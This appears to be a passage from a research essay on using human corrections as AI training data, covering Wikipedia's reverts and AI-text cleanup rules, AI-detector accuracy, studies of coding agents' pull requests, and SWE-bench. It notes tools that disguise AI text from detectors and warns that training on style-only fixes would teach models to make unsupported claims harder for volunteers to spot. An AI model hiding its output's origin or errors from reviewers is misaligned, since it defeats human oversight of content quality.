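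Researchers can introduce such a bias themselves. Tsvetkova and colleagues classed everyone whose edits had all been reverted as a vandal, and they acknowledge that this includes newcomers who gave up after their first contributions were reverted. This rule probably did little harm in a study of long-running exchanges, but in training data it would label those newcomers as malicious.

*Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* avoids another trap. Its researchers did not measure newcomers' quality by whether any of their edits had been reverted, because people who edit more have more chances to be reverted. If 5% of a person's edits get reverted, independently of one another, the chance of at least one revert is 5% after one edit and 64% after twenty. The measure would make the keenest newcomers look like the worst. (Reputation systems that score editors by how much of their text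 survives avoid this particular problem.)

Wikimedia has since replaced ORES with newer models, including revert risk models, and some communities use them to revert edits without human review. In 2024 Turkish Wikipedia became the first to use Automoderator, which reverts an edit when its revert risk score passes a threshold set by the community. These reverts enter the page history alongside human reverts. Unless developers exclude them from the next round of training data, the model will be trained partly on its own reverts.

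## Removal of AI-written text from Wikipedia

Approved bots edit Wikipedia from their own accounts, but people usually paste in chatbot text themselves, and the revision history shows it as an ordinary edit by that person. The history keeps no separate copy of the chatbot's output, so researchers can study corrections of such text only if somebody first recognizes it. The volunteer group WikiProject AI Cleanup has been looking for it since 2023. English Wikipedia has also adopted increasingly strict rules, which make removal faster but make it harder to infer anything from a removal.

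*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) gives an early estimate of how common this text is. The detectors it used flagged about 5% of nearly 3,000 English articles created in August 2024. The researchers calibrated the detectors to a 1% false positive rate on articles from before ChatGPT, so a person may have written about one in five of the flagged articles. The detectors will also have missed some AI-written articles.

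### Checking the text against its sources

The best evidence on what is wrong with chatbot text comes from Wiki Education, a nonprofit whose courses bring in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education describes running the 3,078 new articles from its programs since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram flagged 178 of them (5.8%), none from before ChatGPT's release. About half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles.

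Fewer of the flagged articles than expected, only 7%, cited sources that didn't exist. More than two-thirds failed verification, which means they had plausible sentences citing real, relevant-sounding sources that didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

A claim that fails verification may still be true, and the staff often couldn't tell whether it was. Wiki Education also gives no comparable figure for unflagged articles, so we don't know how much worse the flagged ones were than ordinary student work. Students cite carelessly without AI too, but a student would have to be unusually careless to get nearly every citation wrong.

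These articles date from mid-2025 or earlier, and chatbots have improved a lot since, but the problem has apparently not gone away. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarizes a September 2026 panel discussion, in which nobody gave a new count. The organization's technology chief said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources but usually fail to connect a particular claim to its source. An art historian on the panel had found some failure of verification in every flagged text from his courses. However, he knew the texts had been flagged, and a teacher who looks hard enough will find a bad citation in many human essays.

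In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education began checking its participants' edits with Pangram almost in real time and emailing the people whose text Pangram flagged. Of the 1,406 alerts, 314 (22%) concerned live articles, and most of the others came from exercises and drafts. About 5% of participants had an alert for a live article, compared with the 25% or so that Wiki Education had expected from the earlier trend.

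*Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), Wiki Education's update on the first half of 2026, reports that Pangram flags just over 10% of the content the organization's students add, down from a peak in spring 2025. This figure isn't comparable to the 5%, which counted people with flagged text in live articles. The share may have fallen because fewer students paste from chatbots, or because more use software that makes AI text look human. Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

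### Errors and signs of a chatbot

The cleanup volunteers maintain Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, a long list of what they find. All but two of the table's examples come from this guide. The beetle comes from 林 (2026), *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, a Taiwanese news report on the cleanup, and the leftover phrase comes from Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*.

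| What editors find | Example | What is wrong with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | An article on a beetle cites real German and French sources that are off topic, the French one about a different organism | Readers can't verify it |
| Invented reference | A sentence about news coverage of an Adelaide restaurant cites a report that doesn't exist | Readers can't verify it |
| Exaggerated attribution | "Several publications" praise a singer's lyrics, with two cited | It overstates the evidence |
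| Promotional tone | An Ethiopian town is "vibrant", with "a rich cultural heritage" | It isn't neutral |
| Leftover chatbot phrase | "Up to my last training update" | Possibly nothing else |
| Chatbot formatting | Bold type in odd places, or symbols that Wikipedia's software doesn't use | Possibly nothing else |

An unsupported claim is a fault whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. A leftover chatbot phrase shows that a chatbot was involved and that nobody read the result carefully, but the paragraph around it may still be accurate. Promotional tone is both a fault and a possible sign of chatbot use, since it breaks Wikipedia's rule on neutrality and is common in chatbot output, though publicists also write this way.

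The signs of AI writing are much easier to fix than the errors. Anyone can delete a stray phrase in seconds, but checking a citation means finding and reading the source. The guide therefore advises editors not to treat the signs as the problem, because removing them leaves the deeper faults in place and makes the text harder to identify as AI-written.

The same warning applies to anyone who trains a model on these edits. If thousands of edits in a dataset remove bold type and words like "vibrant", and only a few remove a claim missing from its source, the model will mostly learn to make unsupported claims in plainer prose. Those claims would then be harder for Wikipedia's volunteers to find, because they rely on the style to spot them.

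### How reliable detection is

The guide cites research in which heavy users of language models recognized AI-written articles about 90% of the time. It concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably made one mistake, but this is true only if about half of the pages the expert judges are AI-written. If 50 out of 1,000 new articles are AI-written and the expert is right 90% of the time about both kinds, the expert will tag 45 AI-written articles and 95 human-written ones, so about two thirds of the tags will be wrong. Volunteers do better than this because they mostly look at pages that already seem suspicious.

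Detection software has the same problem with rare cases, and its accuracy depends heavily on the kind of text. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2025) built *WETBench* to test detectors on tasks that Wikipedia editors might give a language model, such as writing a paragraph, summarizing or changing the style of a passage. Trained detectors averaged 78% accuracy, while detectors that need no training averaged 58%, which is not far above guessing.

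Pangram's record at Wiki Education looks far better. Researchers ran student edits from 2015 up to the launch of ChatGPT through it, and it classed all of them as human. But this tests only for false positives, and only on ordinary prose. Pangram raised false alarms about bibliographies and outlines. It also flagged drafts into which students had copied a section of an existing article that someone else had written with a chatbot. Pangram classified that text correctly, but a teacher would have been wrong to accuse the student of using a chatbot.

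Wikipedia's AI Cleanup guide tells volunteers never to use an AI detector's score as their only evidence against an editor. It advises them to find the edit that added the suspect text and check its date, since text added before 2023 was almost certainly written by a person. Searches for typical chatbot phrases often turn up old text that people wrote.

### How the rules developed

The first important rule was a new ground for speedy deletion, a procedure that lets an administrator delete a page without the usual week of discussion. English Wikipedia adopted it in August 2025 as G15, "LLM-generated pages without human review". According to Wikipedia's AI Cleanup policies page, it covered pages that only a large language model (LLM) could plausibly have produced and that editors could assume nobody had reasonably reviewed. Evidence included leftover chatbot phrases and citations of papers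 that don't exist or have nothing to do with the subject. 林 reports that a high score from an AI detector does not count as evidence.

G15 was thus originally a rule against negligence, and it was unlikely to affect someone who used a chatbot and checked the result carefully. The next rule restricted the use of AI itself. Wikipedia's two-sentence guideline on writing articles with large language models, which Willison (2025) dates to 24 November 2025, prohibited editors from using them to generate new articles from scratch. It didn't cover AI text added to existing articles.

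Wikipedia's ban of 20 March 2026 prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions, according to the wording reproduced in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing and accept some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate from another language's Wikipedia, if they meet conditions for checking the result.

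*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes overwhelming support for the rule in a discussion among more than 40 editors, and Library Learning Space (2026) reports a vote of 40 to 2. That is a small number of people to decide a rule for everyone who edits English Wikipedia, but it is not unusual for a site that makes its rules by open discussion. German Wikipedia has also banned AI-written text.

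By June 2026, English Wikipedia also had a guideline called *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, which lets editors remove a person's contributions in bulk. In August, Wikipedia revised criterion G15. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that the criterion now covers "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and lists more technical signs of machine output. Its heading no longer mentions human review.

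### Removal without finding an error

Presumptive removal applies to people with an established history of AI use. One of four further conditions must hold:

- Wikipedia has blocked the person for using AI.
- The person is inactive, with no more than five edits to articles in the past 30 days.
- The person has disclosed the AI use and agreed to the cleanup.
- Editors have agreed on a noticeboard that presumptive removal is appropriate.

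A blocked person must have had time to appeal, usually about a week. Their contributions must also match the timing and pattern of edits that are very likely AI-generated.

If all this holds, editors may revert the person's changes to existing pages "without review". They can also nominate an article for deletion if the person was its only significant author. Unless someone objects within five days, an administrator checks that the nomination meets the requirements and deletes the article. The requirements concern the author and the pattern of edits, so neither step involves opening a source.

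Suppose an editor used a chatbot to add 100 passages, and 70 of them contain a claim their source doesn't support. Presumptive removal deletes all 100. A dataset that labels removed text as faulty will then have 30 wrong labels, and identifying them would require the checking that presumptive removal was meant to avoid.

The ban has a similar effect on single edits, since an editor can now remove an accurate, well-sourced paragraph just because a chatbot wrote it. Some volunteers value human authorship for its own sake. One of them, Barkeep49, told Adair that Wikipedians care that people write their content. A removal for that reason is more like a preferential edit than a correction.

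Wiki Education's removals have a different weakness as training data. When Pangram flags text in a live article, the staff remove it, then ask the person who added it to confirm every claim by quoting the passage it is based on. They allow the text back if the person can. Some participants revert their own edits as soon as they get the email. These removals look like ordinary human reverts in the page history, but they were made because Pangram flagged the text. A new detector trained on them would partly learn to imitate Pangram, including its mistakes, just as a model trained on all reverts learns some of ClueBot NG's mistakes.

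Text that survives a challenge is not necessarily reliable. After its month of checking, Wiki Education proposed some of the worst articles for deletion under a procedure that any editor can stop by objecting. Other editors stopped several of these deletions, even though the staff had found that the AI-written content in the articles was entirely made up.

Researchers should be able to find most presumptive removals by searching edit summaries, where editors are asked to cite the guideline and link to the discussion that justifies the removal. Deleted articles are harder to study because only administrators can see their histories and the public dumps don't include them.

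The restorations may be the most valuable part of this data. Anyone can reverse a presumptive removal, but whoever does so takes responsibility for the text and must check it closely against its sources and rework it where necessary. If people follow this rule, restored text has been checked more thoroughly than most text on Wikipedia, and any changes they made to it are corrections of machine output. Hash matching will miss the reworked passages, though.

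### Why defenders accept the loss

Defenders of these rules mostly point to the time editors spend checking AI-written text. A chatbot writes an article in under a minute, but checking one can take hours. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument that Wikipedia must be able to delete bogus text as quickly as people can generate it. Before the March ban, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, more and more reports to administrators concerned language models, and editors felt overwhelmed. AI agents make the imbalance worse. Earlier in March, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited other pages. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the ban, pointed out to Adair that an agent can work around the clock.

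Wiki Education goes further, saying its staff would spend far longer verifying AI-written articles than researching and writing them from scratch. That is plausible when sources support few of the claims. If one sentence in ten is supported, an editor has to check ten sentences to keep one, so checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than a tenth of the time it takes to write a new sentence from a source. If nine in ten are supported, checking is usually the better choice. The argument for removing text unread therefore depends on the error rate, which could fall as chatbots improve, and presumptive removal produces no evidence of whether it has.

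For an encyclopedia with too few reviewers, the argument still seems sound to me when the person has a documented record of bad AI edits, but it is weaker when the only evidence is that their writing style resembles AI's. In the thread *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article they had mostly written themselves, and failing to get a remedy from Wikipedia's arbitration committee or the Wikimedia Foundation. This is one person's account of an ongoing dispute, but at the error rates above, other editors must have been wrongly accused too.

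### Reasons to hide AI use

A ban also gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. The Slop, a news site run by AI, reports that one opponent of the March guideline said it would encourage editors to lie. Presumptive removal adds to this incentive, because an editor who admits to using a chatbot and agrees to a cleanup can lose a whole series of edits without anyone reading them, while one who denies it keeps them unless others gather enough evidence of chatbot use.

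Supporters could reply that disclosure was never reliable. The same report quotes an editor who thinks almost nobody reviews AI text well enough, though most people believe they do. If the editor is right, a rule allowing reviewed AI text would mainly have let in text that people wrongly believed they had reviewed well enough.

The AI text that volunteers identify comes disproportionately from careless users, such as those who paste in a chatbot's answer with its closing remarks still attached. Volunteers have a harder time catching people who rewrite the answer and check its sources, or who run it through a tool that disguises AI writing and check nothing. The error rate of the identified text is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for AI text in general.

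Wikipedia's newer software may strengthen this effect. Since September 2026, the English edition's visual editor has warned users who paste text containing hidden data from a major chatbot. The warning will stop some people who didn't know the rules, but others will remove the hidden data, which is one of the few objective marks of AI-written text that a researcher could have used.

Corrections made before anyone suspected a chatbot may be better, because those editors were objecting to the content rather than to who or what had written it. Wikipedia's AI Cleanup guide notes that editors have often fixed invented facts and mismatched sources in AI text, sometimes repeatedly, without knowing why the text had so many errors. A researcher could start from edits that contain unmistakable chatbot phrases, follow the same passages through later versions and collect the changes people made before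 the first mention of AI. The collection would still miss most unsupported claims, because the text that Wiki Education removed had usually looked fine until someone opened the cited source.

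## Accepted and rejected pull requests from coding agents

Many coding agents identify themselves on GitHub, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers often have to guess whether a chatbot wrote a passage. Projects merge or close the agents' pull requests one by one, so GitHub holds a very large record of human decisions about machine-written code. The obvious way to use this record, treating merged requests as good code and rejected ones as bad, seems to mislabel about half of the rejected requests.

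### The AIDev dataset

Most of the research uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) wrote for 116,211 projects up to 1 August 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026). For most of these requests, it has little more than the title, description, dates and outcome. For 33,596 requests to 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, it also has the comments, reviews and commits, with the changes to each file. A researcher can follow such a request from the agent's first version through the reviewers' objections to the final code.

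*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) lists the simple searches the team used to find the pull requests. The team identified Devin's requests by its account, Claude Code's by its co-author line, and those from Codex, Copilot and Cursor by branch names that start with the tool's name. For Copilot, the team also checked the account.

These searches miss unsigned work and everything that developers commit without a pull request. Khosravani and Mockus compared AIDev with their own search of commits. AIDev lacked 79% of the Claude Code adopters they had found, while their search missed nearly all of the Codex adopters. The two methods also show different mixes of agent work, with more new features in pull requests and more maintenance in commits.

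Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, removed 1,044 of the 6,618 pull requests in AIDev's human comparison group because bots or agents had written them. Horikawa and colleagues advise researchers to read "human", even after such a cleanup, as meaning only that nobody found a trace of an agent.

Codex wrote nearly two-thirds of the 33,596 pull requests, so overall figures for agents mostly reflect Codex. The data is also old for this field. Agents have improved a lot since 2025, and by GitHub's count they opened more than a hundred times as many pull requests in September 2026 alone as AIDev contains.

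### Merge rates by agent and task

Three teams calculated merge rates from AIDev. Li and colleagues used data up to 22 June 2025 from projects with at least 500 stars. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) used all 33,596 requests. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) left out those still open.

| Author of the request | 500+ stars, June 2025 | 100+ stars, August 2025 | 100+ stars, August 2025, closed requests only |
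|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76.8% | – | 82.6% |
| Codex | 65.3% | 82.6% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 65.2% | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 59.0% | 71.3% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 53.8% | 55.5% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 43.0% | 55.0% |

The rates rose between June and August, but the later figures include less popular projects, so the agents may not have improved. Leaving out open requests makes a large difference for Copilot, because 22% of its requests were still waiting for a decision. Russo (2026) points out in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that AIDev's last recorded decision came less than four hours after its last request, so the newest requests had hardly any time to receive a decision.

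Acceptance rates also varied by type of task. In Ehsani and colleagues' data, projects merged 84% of the agents' changes to documentation and 79% of their changes to continuous integration (CI), the automatic builds and tests that run on each new version. The rates were lowest for bug fixes (64%) and performance improvements (55%). In the June data, two agents had higher acceptance rates for documentation than people, whose rate was 76.5%. Codex reached 88.6% and Claude Code 85.7%, though Claude Code's figure comes from only 14 requests. For features, bug fixes and performance, agents' rates were well below people's.

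The newest figures cover only infrastructure code, the files that set up servers, networks and access rights. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, collected 349,156 pull requests for such code from January 2025 to May 2026. Projects merged 78.9% of the human requests, 76.3% of those that openly came from an agent, and 87.4% of those in which only the commits revealed that an agent had been involved.

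The third group's overall merge rate is higher than the humans' because developers use these agents in projects that also merge more human requests (86.2%, compared with 75.6% elsewhere). When Barrak and colleagues compared requests within the same project and adjusted for size, month and software, the third group's merge rate was 4.0 percentage points lower than the humans', and the rate for openly agent-written requests was 10.4 points lower.

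Projects also merged a larger share of Copilot's infrastructure pull requests when a developer submitted the work (86.6%) than when Copilot opened the request itself (70.3%). Developers may check the code more carefully before submitting it under their own names, or they may leave different tasks to Copilot alone.

Russo compared pull requests from agents and humans in the same 280 projects and found that rejection rates differed more between projects for agents' requests than for humans'. The variance between projects was 2.4 times as large for agents. An agent's merge rate therefore depends partly on which projects it worked on.

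### How 717 requests ended

To find out what a merge or a rejection means, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 pull requests for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* They started with AIDev's 11,048 closed requests to projects with at least 500 stars and removed 1,249 that only bots had reviewed. They call the other 9,799 "human-reviewed", but a person can't have commented on all of them, because a third of the rejected requests they read had neither comments nor failed tests.

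The sample contained 353 rejected and 364 merged pull requests, drawn roughly in proportion to each agent's share. Two people classified each request independently. They agreed closely on the rejected requests and completely on the merged ones.

| Agent | Clear agent failure | Workflow reason | No visible reason | Rejected requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 54 | 19 | 40 | 113 |
| Devin | 37 | 69 | 47 | 153 |
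| Copilot | 19 | 17 | 21 | 57 |
| Cursor | 15 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| Claude Code | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| All | 126 (35.7%) | 110 (31.2%) | 117 (33.1%) | 353 |

A rejection counted as an agent failure if a test or another automatic check had failed, or if a reviewer had written that the change didn't work. The workflow reasons included duplicates, changes replaced by another request, long inactivity and requests opened only as a test. The third group, silent rejections, had no recorded reason. For example, somebody closed one of Copilot's requests to the Aspire project without merging it or explaining why, after a long discussion, several commits and repeated test runs.

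Of the 364 merged requests, 288 (79.1%) showed no feedback loop or commits from a reviewer. In 28 cases (7.7%), the agent revised its code after a reviewer's comments, and in another 28 a reviewer added their own commits, so reviewers influenced the code in 15.4% of the merges. The remaining 20 were unclear. These reviewers mostly dealt with missing tests, CI settings and the project's conventions, and seldom with what the code was supposed to do.

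Copilot and Devin account for 54 of the 56 merges that needed a reviewer's help. Reviewers helped with 29 of Copilot's 49 merged requests but only one of Codex's 167. This doesn't show that Codex wrote better code, because Codex works through the developer's account. The developer may have corrected the code before opening the request, and GitHub would have no record of it.

Merged requests that include a reviewer's own commits are the useful ones for collecting correction triples. If 7.7% of all 6,179 merged requests in the filtered data include such commits, there are about 475. The share for Claude Code may be much higher than the sample suggests. Peralta and colleagues read only eight of its merged requests and found no reviewer involvement, but *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which nearly half of Claude Code's merged requests had needed human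 revision. That study may also have counted changes by the developer who launched the agent.

### Rejections as labels for bad code

Suppose a developer trains a model to recognize bad code and labels all 353 rejected requests as bad. The label is right for the 126 clear failures and wrong for the 110 workflow closures. The rest depends on the silent rejections. If s is the share of them that really had bad code, then

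> share of correct labels = (126 + 117 × s) / 353

The share of correct labels is 35.7% if none of the unexplained rejections had bad code and 68.8% if all of them did. If bad code was as common among them as among the explained rejections, 53.4% of the labels are correct, which is not much better than a coin toss.

The range also depends on the agent. Between 48% and 83% of the labels would be right for Codex, and between 24% and 55% for Devin. A model trained on both would get much worse labels for Devin's code, and the developer couldn't tell this from the labels alone.

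Peralta and colleagues suggest treating silent rejections separately or leaving them out. That makes the labels more predictable but hardly more accurate, because the 236 explained rejections still include 110 workflow closures. To remove those closures, someone has to read the discussions or train a program to read them.

The limits of 35.7% and 68.8% aren't strict either. A request closed for a workflow reason, such as being a duplicate, can also contain a bug that nobody looked for. Conversely, a failed check can come from a problem in the project's test setup. Sampling adds about five percentage points of uncertainty to each limit.

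Replaced pull requests could provide more information than a label. If a maintainer closes an agent's patch in favor of another and links to it, the two patches form a preference pair, recording a choice between solutions to the same problem. However, the replacement may just be the same agent's next attempt, and the maintainer may have preferred it because it was more up to date.

Merged code isn't reliably good. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues ran a security scanner on 675 security-related pull requests from AIDev (*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, 2026). The scanner found at least one new weakness in 104 of them (15.4%), such as a way for attackers to run their own commands, though scanners also raise false alarms. Projects merged many of the flagged requests anyway. *Merged, Not Measured* mentions a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes that concluded that a merge is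 a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research by Rahman and Shihab, which found that developers change agents' code less often than human code after the merge, but that when they do, they are usually correcting it.

### Why other studies found different reasons

Several teams have sorted rejected requests from AIDev by reason, and their results look very different. Ehsani and colleagues read 600 rejected requests of all kinds. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) read 306 unmerged bug fixes for *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*. Rabbi and colleagues read the 219 rejected requests among the security changes they studied, and Nakashima and colleagues read 545 agent requests and 109 human ones. The last column below totals each study's categories for code faults, such as bugs, failed tests and poor design.

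| Rejected agent requests | Agents | No stated reason or no real review | Fault in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 of all kinds (Peralta's sample) | Five, in proportion | 33% | 36% |
| 600 of all kinds | Five, balanced | 38% | 22% |
| 306 bug fixes | Four, without Codex | 49% | 17% |
| 219 security changes | Five | 39% | 24% |
| 545 of all kinds | Five, in equal numbers | 69% | 2% |

The largest difference, between 36% and 2%, is probably because the teams accepted different evidence. Nakashima and colleagues looked for a stated reason in the review discussion. If an agent's patch failed its tests and somebody closed it without comment, Nakashima's team recorded no reason, whereas Peralta and colleagues recorded an agent failure. Ehsani and colleagues also used test results, and failed builds or tests make up 99 of their 133 cases of faulty code.

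Inactivity causes a similar problem. The 38% reported by Ehsani and colleagues covers requests that no person had meaningfully engaged with, often because a bot closed them after a long wait. Abujadallah and colleagues counted automatic closures separately, as 17% of their bug fixes, so their total for both kinds of neglect is 67%. Peralta and colleagues classified inactivity as a workflow reason.

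The agent itself closed some of these requests. Devin closes its requests after a week without activity, and inactivity accounted for 32% of Devin's rejections in Nakashima and colleagues' sample. The choice of agents therefore affects the results, but it can't explain why 69% of rejections had no feedback, because that share would be about 72% if each agent were weighted by its actual number of rejections.

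Studying one kind of task brings out reasons for rejection that a general sample can hide. Abujadallah and colleagues chose bug fixes because they expected technical reasons to be more common there. They left out Codex because a branch name alone doesn't show what Codex contributed to a fix. In 26 of the 306 cases, the service itself had failed. The agent had become unreachable, produced nothing usable or hit a request limit. Some of these pull requests contained no code, so it would be wrong to label them as bad code.

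The classifications are also less certain than the percentages suggest. Abujadallah and colleagues' two readers disagreed on how to classify 93 of the 306 requests, and a third reader helped settle them. Ehsani and colleagues calculated their percentages from 600 requests, but 38 of these had disappeared from GitHub before anyone could classify them. Excluding those 38, the share with no real review is 41%.

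If every rejection counts as bad code, between 24% and 64% of the labels are right in Ehsani and colleagues' sample, and between 17% and 66% in Abujadallah and colleagues'. The upper limits are still similar, and in both samples about a third of the labels are wrong even under the most favorable assumption.

### Reasons found only for agents

Nakashima and colleagues report seven reasons for rejection that appeared only among the agents' pull requests, including oversized requests, changes that add no value, overly complicated solutions, missing access to information the agent needed, and distrust of AI-written code. In the one case of open distrust, the project's owner closed a Claude Code pull request and labeled it "SLOP".

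This finding is weaker than it sounds. One of the seven "reasons" is "not sure", meaning the readers couldn't interpret the comments. The sample also had five times as many agent requests as human ones, so rare reasons were more likely to turn up among the agent requests. Eight of the 545 agent requests were too large. If human requests were too large equally often, a sample of 109 human requests would still have about a 20% chance of including none. For a reason that appeared only once among the agent requests, that chance is about 82%.

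Oversized requests may still be a problem for agents. In the infrastructure data, the typical agent request changed about 250 to 300 lines, compared with 71 for a person's. Open distrust of AI is rare in the other studies as well, accounting for 1.8% of the rejected security changes. Barrak and colleagues looked closely at 60 rejected infrastructure requests from the task types where agents did worst, and found four closures that explicitly concerned AI-written work. Maintainers who distrust AI may close a request without giving that reason.

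### Silent rejections

People's pull requests are also often rejected without explanation. In Nakashima and colleagues' sample, 62.4% of rejected human requests had no feedback, compared with 69.0% of rejected agent requests. The lack of feedback is therefore mostly ordinary practice on GitHub and only slightly a reaction to AI. The gap is wider for infrastructure code, where the reason was unclear for an estimated 42% of rejected human requests and 75% of those that openly came from an agent.

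In many silent rejections, the person who opened the request also closed it, so no maintainer judged it. Some developers only want to see what an agent will do. One recorded this reason, writing that a request was "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this". Someone who asks an agent for three versions and merges the best one could leave two silent rejections, even if all three worked.

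Nakashima and colleagues propose two simple rules for filtering these cases out. The first drops every request that its author closed within seven days, and the second drops requests closed within 45 days by somebody who never commented. The rules help but make many mistakes. Averaged over silent and explained rejections, precision was 69% for the first rule and 73% for the second, compared with about 50% for guessing.

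Filtering can also make the remaining data less representative. Reviewers presumably explain themselves more often when a patch is worth discussing, so filtering would remove both hopeless patches and casual experiments. The 53.4% estimate above depends on bug fixes and security changes with a stated reason being typical of the rest, which they may not be.

### Who does the reviewing

In AIDev's popular projects, Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61.4% of the agents' pull requests. Only AI agents or bots had commented on another 22.7%, and a person took part in the remaining 15.9%. The last figure overstates human review because it counts requests where a person only wrote "thanks" or told the agent to run the tests again. Human review can also go unrecorded, since a maintainer can read a patch carefully and merge it without leaving a comment.

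The speed of many merges suggests that people often merged code without reading it carefully. Russo found that projects merged 57.7% of the accepted agent requests within six minutes. Requests that drew a review or comment typically took 2.2 hours. Projects with both agent and human authors merged 9.6% of agent requests within two minutes without any recorded review, compared with 2.9% of human requests. However, the person who merged such a request may also have launched the agent, and may already have checked the code on their own computer.

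Pull requests from agents don't seem to receive less human attention than those from people in the same project. Duma and colleagues found that a person took part in the review of about 30% of pull requests in both groups. But when an agent had written the code, 26% of the human comments were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% when a person had written it. Someone who collects human comments as evaluations would have to remove these instructions first.

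Whether an agent's pull request gets reviewed depends on the task. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some requests without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes. For human requests, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. Maintainers seem to focus on reviewing riskier changes, so an unreviewed merge of an agent's tests is especially weak evidence that the tests are good.

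The reviewing bots often come from the same company as the agent. In the June 2025 data, Copilot's review bot wrote 91% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests, and Cursor's bot wrote 54% of those on Cursor's pull requests. If the bot and the agent rely on similar models, the bot may miss the mistakes the agent tends to make. Developers also seem to trust AI reviewers less. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite research in which developers adopted AI reviewers' suggestions far less often than human reviewers' suggestions.

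### Extra review and who pays for it

When people review agents' code, the discussions run slightly longer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found 11.8% more rounds of comments than in human reviews of human code, which averaged 1.76 rounds. The difference is about one extra round in every five conversations. Some of the extra rounds come from agents that answer every comment, and these replies don't necessarily take much of the reviewer's time.

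More worryingly, the same study found that a reviewer's first comments led to a related code change without further discussion in 47.6% of conversations about human code, but in 17.5% of those about agents' code.

Rejected patches also take time to review. Projects rejected 46% of the bug fixes from the four agents that Abujadallah and colleagues studied, and those fixes drew about as many comments as the merged ones. Nearly half of the commenting therefore went into code that nobody used. The typical fix with a wrong or incomplete implementation had 103 changed lines to review. The effort wasn't always wasted, since a failed patch can show a maintainer what the right fix would be.

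Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries how they handle pull requests from coding agents. Most did not treat AI authorship as a reason to reject. They wanted a limited change with a clear purpose, evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. If these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, which the paper calls "reviewability debt". The survey records what people say they do, and tired maintainers with many open requests may behave differently.

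In Russo's data from mid-2025, project owners and members launched 43.8% of the agents' pull requests, while people with no formal connection to the project launched only 3.7%. He couldn't identify who had launched about a fifth of them. Most of the review work in these projects therefore probably fell on the teams that used the agents, although the usual complaint is that strangers send AI-written code to overworked volunteers. This pattern may have changed as agents spread. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, in which the merge rate for one-time contributors fell by 18% relative to the expected trend as projects came under more pressure from AI-written contributions.

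Projects have started to respond with rules. Hora and Robbes, also cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. About three-quarters of these policies required human involvement, and half required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Disclosure would make agents' work easier to identify, but it wouldn't explain why requests are rejected. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that reviewers record the reason with a short tag, such as "risk", "test" or "design", when they close a request. Adding a tag takes a few seconds, but it would mainly benefit researchers and AI companies, so maintainers have little reason to add one unless GitHub makes it part of closing a request.

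## Merged patches and review comments as training data and tests

GitHub's record of people reviewing one another's code goes back much further than coding agents' pull requests, and AI developers use it to train and test models. They treat a merged patch as the right answer to a problem, the tests that came with it as a grader, and a reviewer's comment as the reason for the next version of the code. All three uses assume that the people involved wrote down what they wanted, which they often didn't do.

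### How a pull request becomes a test problem

The best-known test of this kind is SWE-bench, released in 2023. *PR4Code* (Donato, Mariani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 2,294 pairs of issues (bug reports or requests for changes) and pull requests from 12 Python projects. Django, a framework for building websites, alone supplies 850 of the problems, according to *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026).

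One Django issue concerned login code that queried the database even when there was no username to look up. The merged patch added two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing. The benchmark turns this into a test problem by giving a model the issue text and the project as it was before the fix. The model writes its own patch without seeing the merged one.

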